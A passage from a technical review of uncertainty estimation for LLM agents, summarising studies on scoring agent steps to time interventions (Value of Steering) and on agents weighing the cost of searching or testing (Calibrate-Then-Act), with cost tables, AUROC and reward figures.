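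They took 1,864 completed runs, returned to every step before the last, gave the agent a message and let it continue to the end. They used four kinds of intervention. In the first, reflection, the agent's own model reviewed its progress towards the goal. In the second, a critic checked the work so far in a copy of the environment and suggested a correction. In the third, another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chose the next action. In the fourth, memory-based guidance, the agent's model acted as an adviser, using notes on how the agent had failed at other tasks. This produced about 82,000 continuations, an average of about 44 per original run.

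They computed 14 uncertainty scores at every step and left out methods that need several generations. The table gives the extra tokens per step on AppWorld.

| Score | Gemma | Gemma, cached | Qwen | Qwen, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 150 | 150 | 118 | 118 |
| P(True) | 7,559 | 33 | 8,857 | 37 |
| Stated confidence, as a separate question | 7,604 | 75 | 8,903 | 75 |
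| The agent's own step, for comparison | 7,529 | 7,529 | 8,828 | 8,828 |

Asking the agent about its own action doubles the number of tokens if the history isn't cached, because the model has to read it all again. Caching reduces the increase to about 1% or less.

The pointwise mutual information in this table is a different quantity from the epistemic term of the decomposition. The extra pass reads only the action, so the score must compare the probability of the action's tokens with and without the agent's history $c$:

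$$\mathrm{PMI}(y_t)=\log_2\frac{p(y_t\mid c,\,y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

A token scores 6.3 bits if its probability is 0.8 with the history and 0.01 without it, but only 0.3 bits if those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. The score therefore measures how strongly the action depends on what the agent has read, and a low score may reveal an agent that ignores its instructions. It uses one checkpoint and one action, so it takes little computation but can't measure disagreement between versions of the model.

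The scores were moderately good at identifying failing runs. A classifier that used all 14 reached an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen on AppWorld. But the scores were poor at identifying when to intervene. Li and colleagues compared how each score ranked the steps within a failed run with how much intervening at each step helped. For memory-based guidance, the best score was P(True), with a median rank correlation of 0.15. Every score had a negative correlation in at least a quarter of the runs.

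P(True) was one of the worst scores for detecting failing runs with Gemma, and with Qwen its AUROC was 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Yet for both models and all four interventions, its top-ranked step was the best moment to intervene more often than a random step was. A developer who chose a score by its AUROC for detecting failures would have rejected the one most useful for timing interventions.

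Intervening at the wrong time makes an agent perform worse. When Li and colleagues intervened at a random point in runs that would have succeeded, the average score fell by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving memory-based guidance once in every run, even at a step chosen from training data, lowered Qwen's result on AppWorld by 9.9 percentage points.

The proposed solution, Value of Steering, learns from recorded outcomes how much an intervention is likely to help at each step. It uses all 14 scores and sets its threshold to limit how many successful runs it disturbs. It raised performance by an average of 8.7 points across the three benchmarks and two models when it could return to an earlier step after the run finished, and by 6.9 points when it had to decide during the run. The larger gain requires undoing the agent's actions, which is impossible after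 a real purchase.

Some of the improvement comes from trying again. To measure this, Li and colleagues also returned to the same steps and let the agent continue without any message. After they subtracted the effect of retrying, the method's gain fell from 10.7 to 5.0 points for Gemma on ALFWorld, and the gain during the run disappeared for Qwen on AppWorld.

Li and colleagues also trained the same system to predict which runs would fail instead of how much an intervention would help. When this version could go back, Gemma completed 69.3% of the AppWorld tasks, hardly better than the 69.0% it completed without any intervention. With the system trained on the measured benefit, Gemma completed 73.4%. This is strong evidence that a good AUROC for predicting failures doesn't guarantee better decisions.

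None of the 14 scores estimates mutual information between the action and the model's parameters, so whether it would work better remains an open question. Among systems trained on one kind of score, P(True) was best in nine of the twelve settings, so pointwise mutual information was best in at most three. Stated confidence did poorly, partly because Gemma gave a confidence of 1.0 at 86% of its steps. The learned system also takes considerable computation, with 44 continuations per run. These only have to be generated once, but each new agent, task or kind of intervention requires a new set.

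### Weighing the cost of finding out more

An agent can also use an uncertainty estimate itself to decide whether another search or test is worth running. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives the agent explicit probabilities and lets it reason about the choice. The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025.

In their simplest test, one of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can guess immediately, or check a box first, which multiplies its reward by a discount factor. Suppose the boxes have a 4%, 68% and 28% chance of containing the prize, and the factor is 0.2. Guessing the second box is worth 0.68 on average. Checking it first is worth $0.68\times0.2+0.32\times0.875\times0.2=0.192$, because the agent would guess the third box if the second were empty. Checking would give the agent information, but the discount reduces the expected reward by more than the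 information adds.

The model followed the best strategy in 94% of cases when given the probabilities and in 23% without them. When it had the probabilities but didn't use step-by-step reasoning, the figure was only 20%. So even a small model can weigh information against cost when it is given the probabilities and uses step-by-step reasoning.

For real questions, those probabilities have to come from an estimate. Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, and recalibrated the answers with labelled questions. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. The agent should search if

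$$\gamma\,p_{\text{search}}\ \ge\ p_{\text{direct}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount for searching and the two probabilities are its chances of being right with and without a search. If it is right 58% of the time after searching, and a search halves the reward, it should search only when its chance of answering correctly from memory is 29% or less.

The agent earned an average reward of 0.293 on 1,000 questions with these estimates in its prompt, and 0.283 without them. It earned 0.213 when it always searched and 0.226 when it never did. Most of the benefit therefore came from letting the model choose whether to search, and the estimates added only 0.010.

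A search helps only if the uncertainty is reducible, but the rule doesn't use mutual information. Ding and colleagues use the same $p_{\text{search}}$ for every question, so their rule treats an obscure fact and the result of a future lottery draw alike if the agent is equally unsure of both. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty could improve the decision about whether to search, but they didn't test one.

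In another task, the agent had to read a data file whose format it could only guess from the filename. It could test its guess or run its code immediately, and both carried a penalty that reduced the reward. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, always tested first, whatever the penalties. Adding estimated probabilities for each format made the agent adapt to the penalties and raised its average reward from 0.259 to 0.268. The improvement was statistically significant at two of the four penalty settings.

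This advantage depended on the quality of the estimates. When Ding and colleagues corrupted 40% of the predictions, the reward fell to 0.251, the same as when they gave every format equal probability and slightly below that of the agent trained without estimates. When the predictions were confidently wrong, the reward fell to 0.203.
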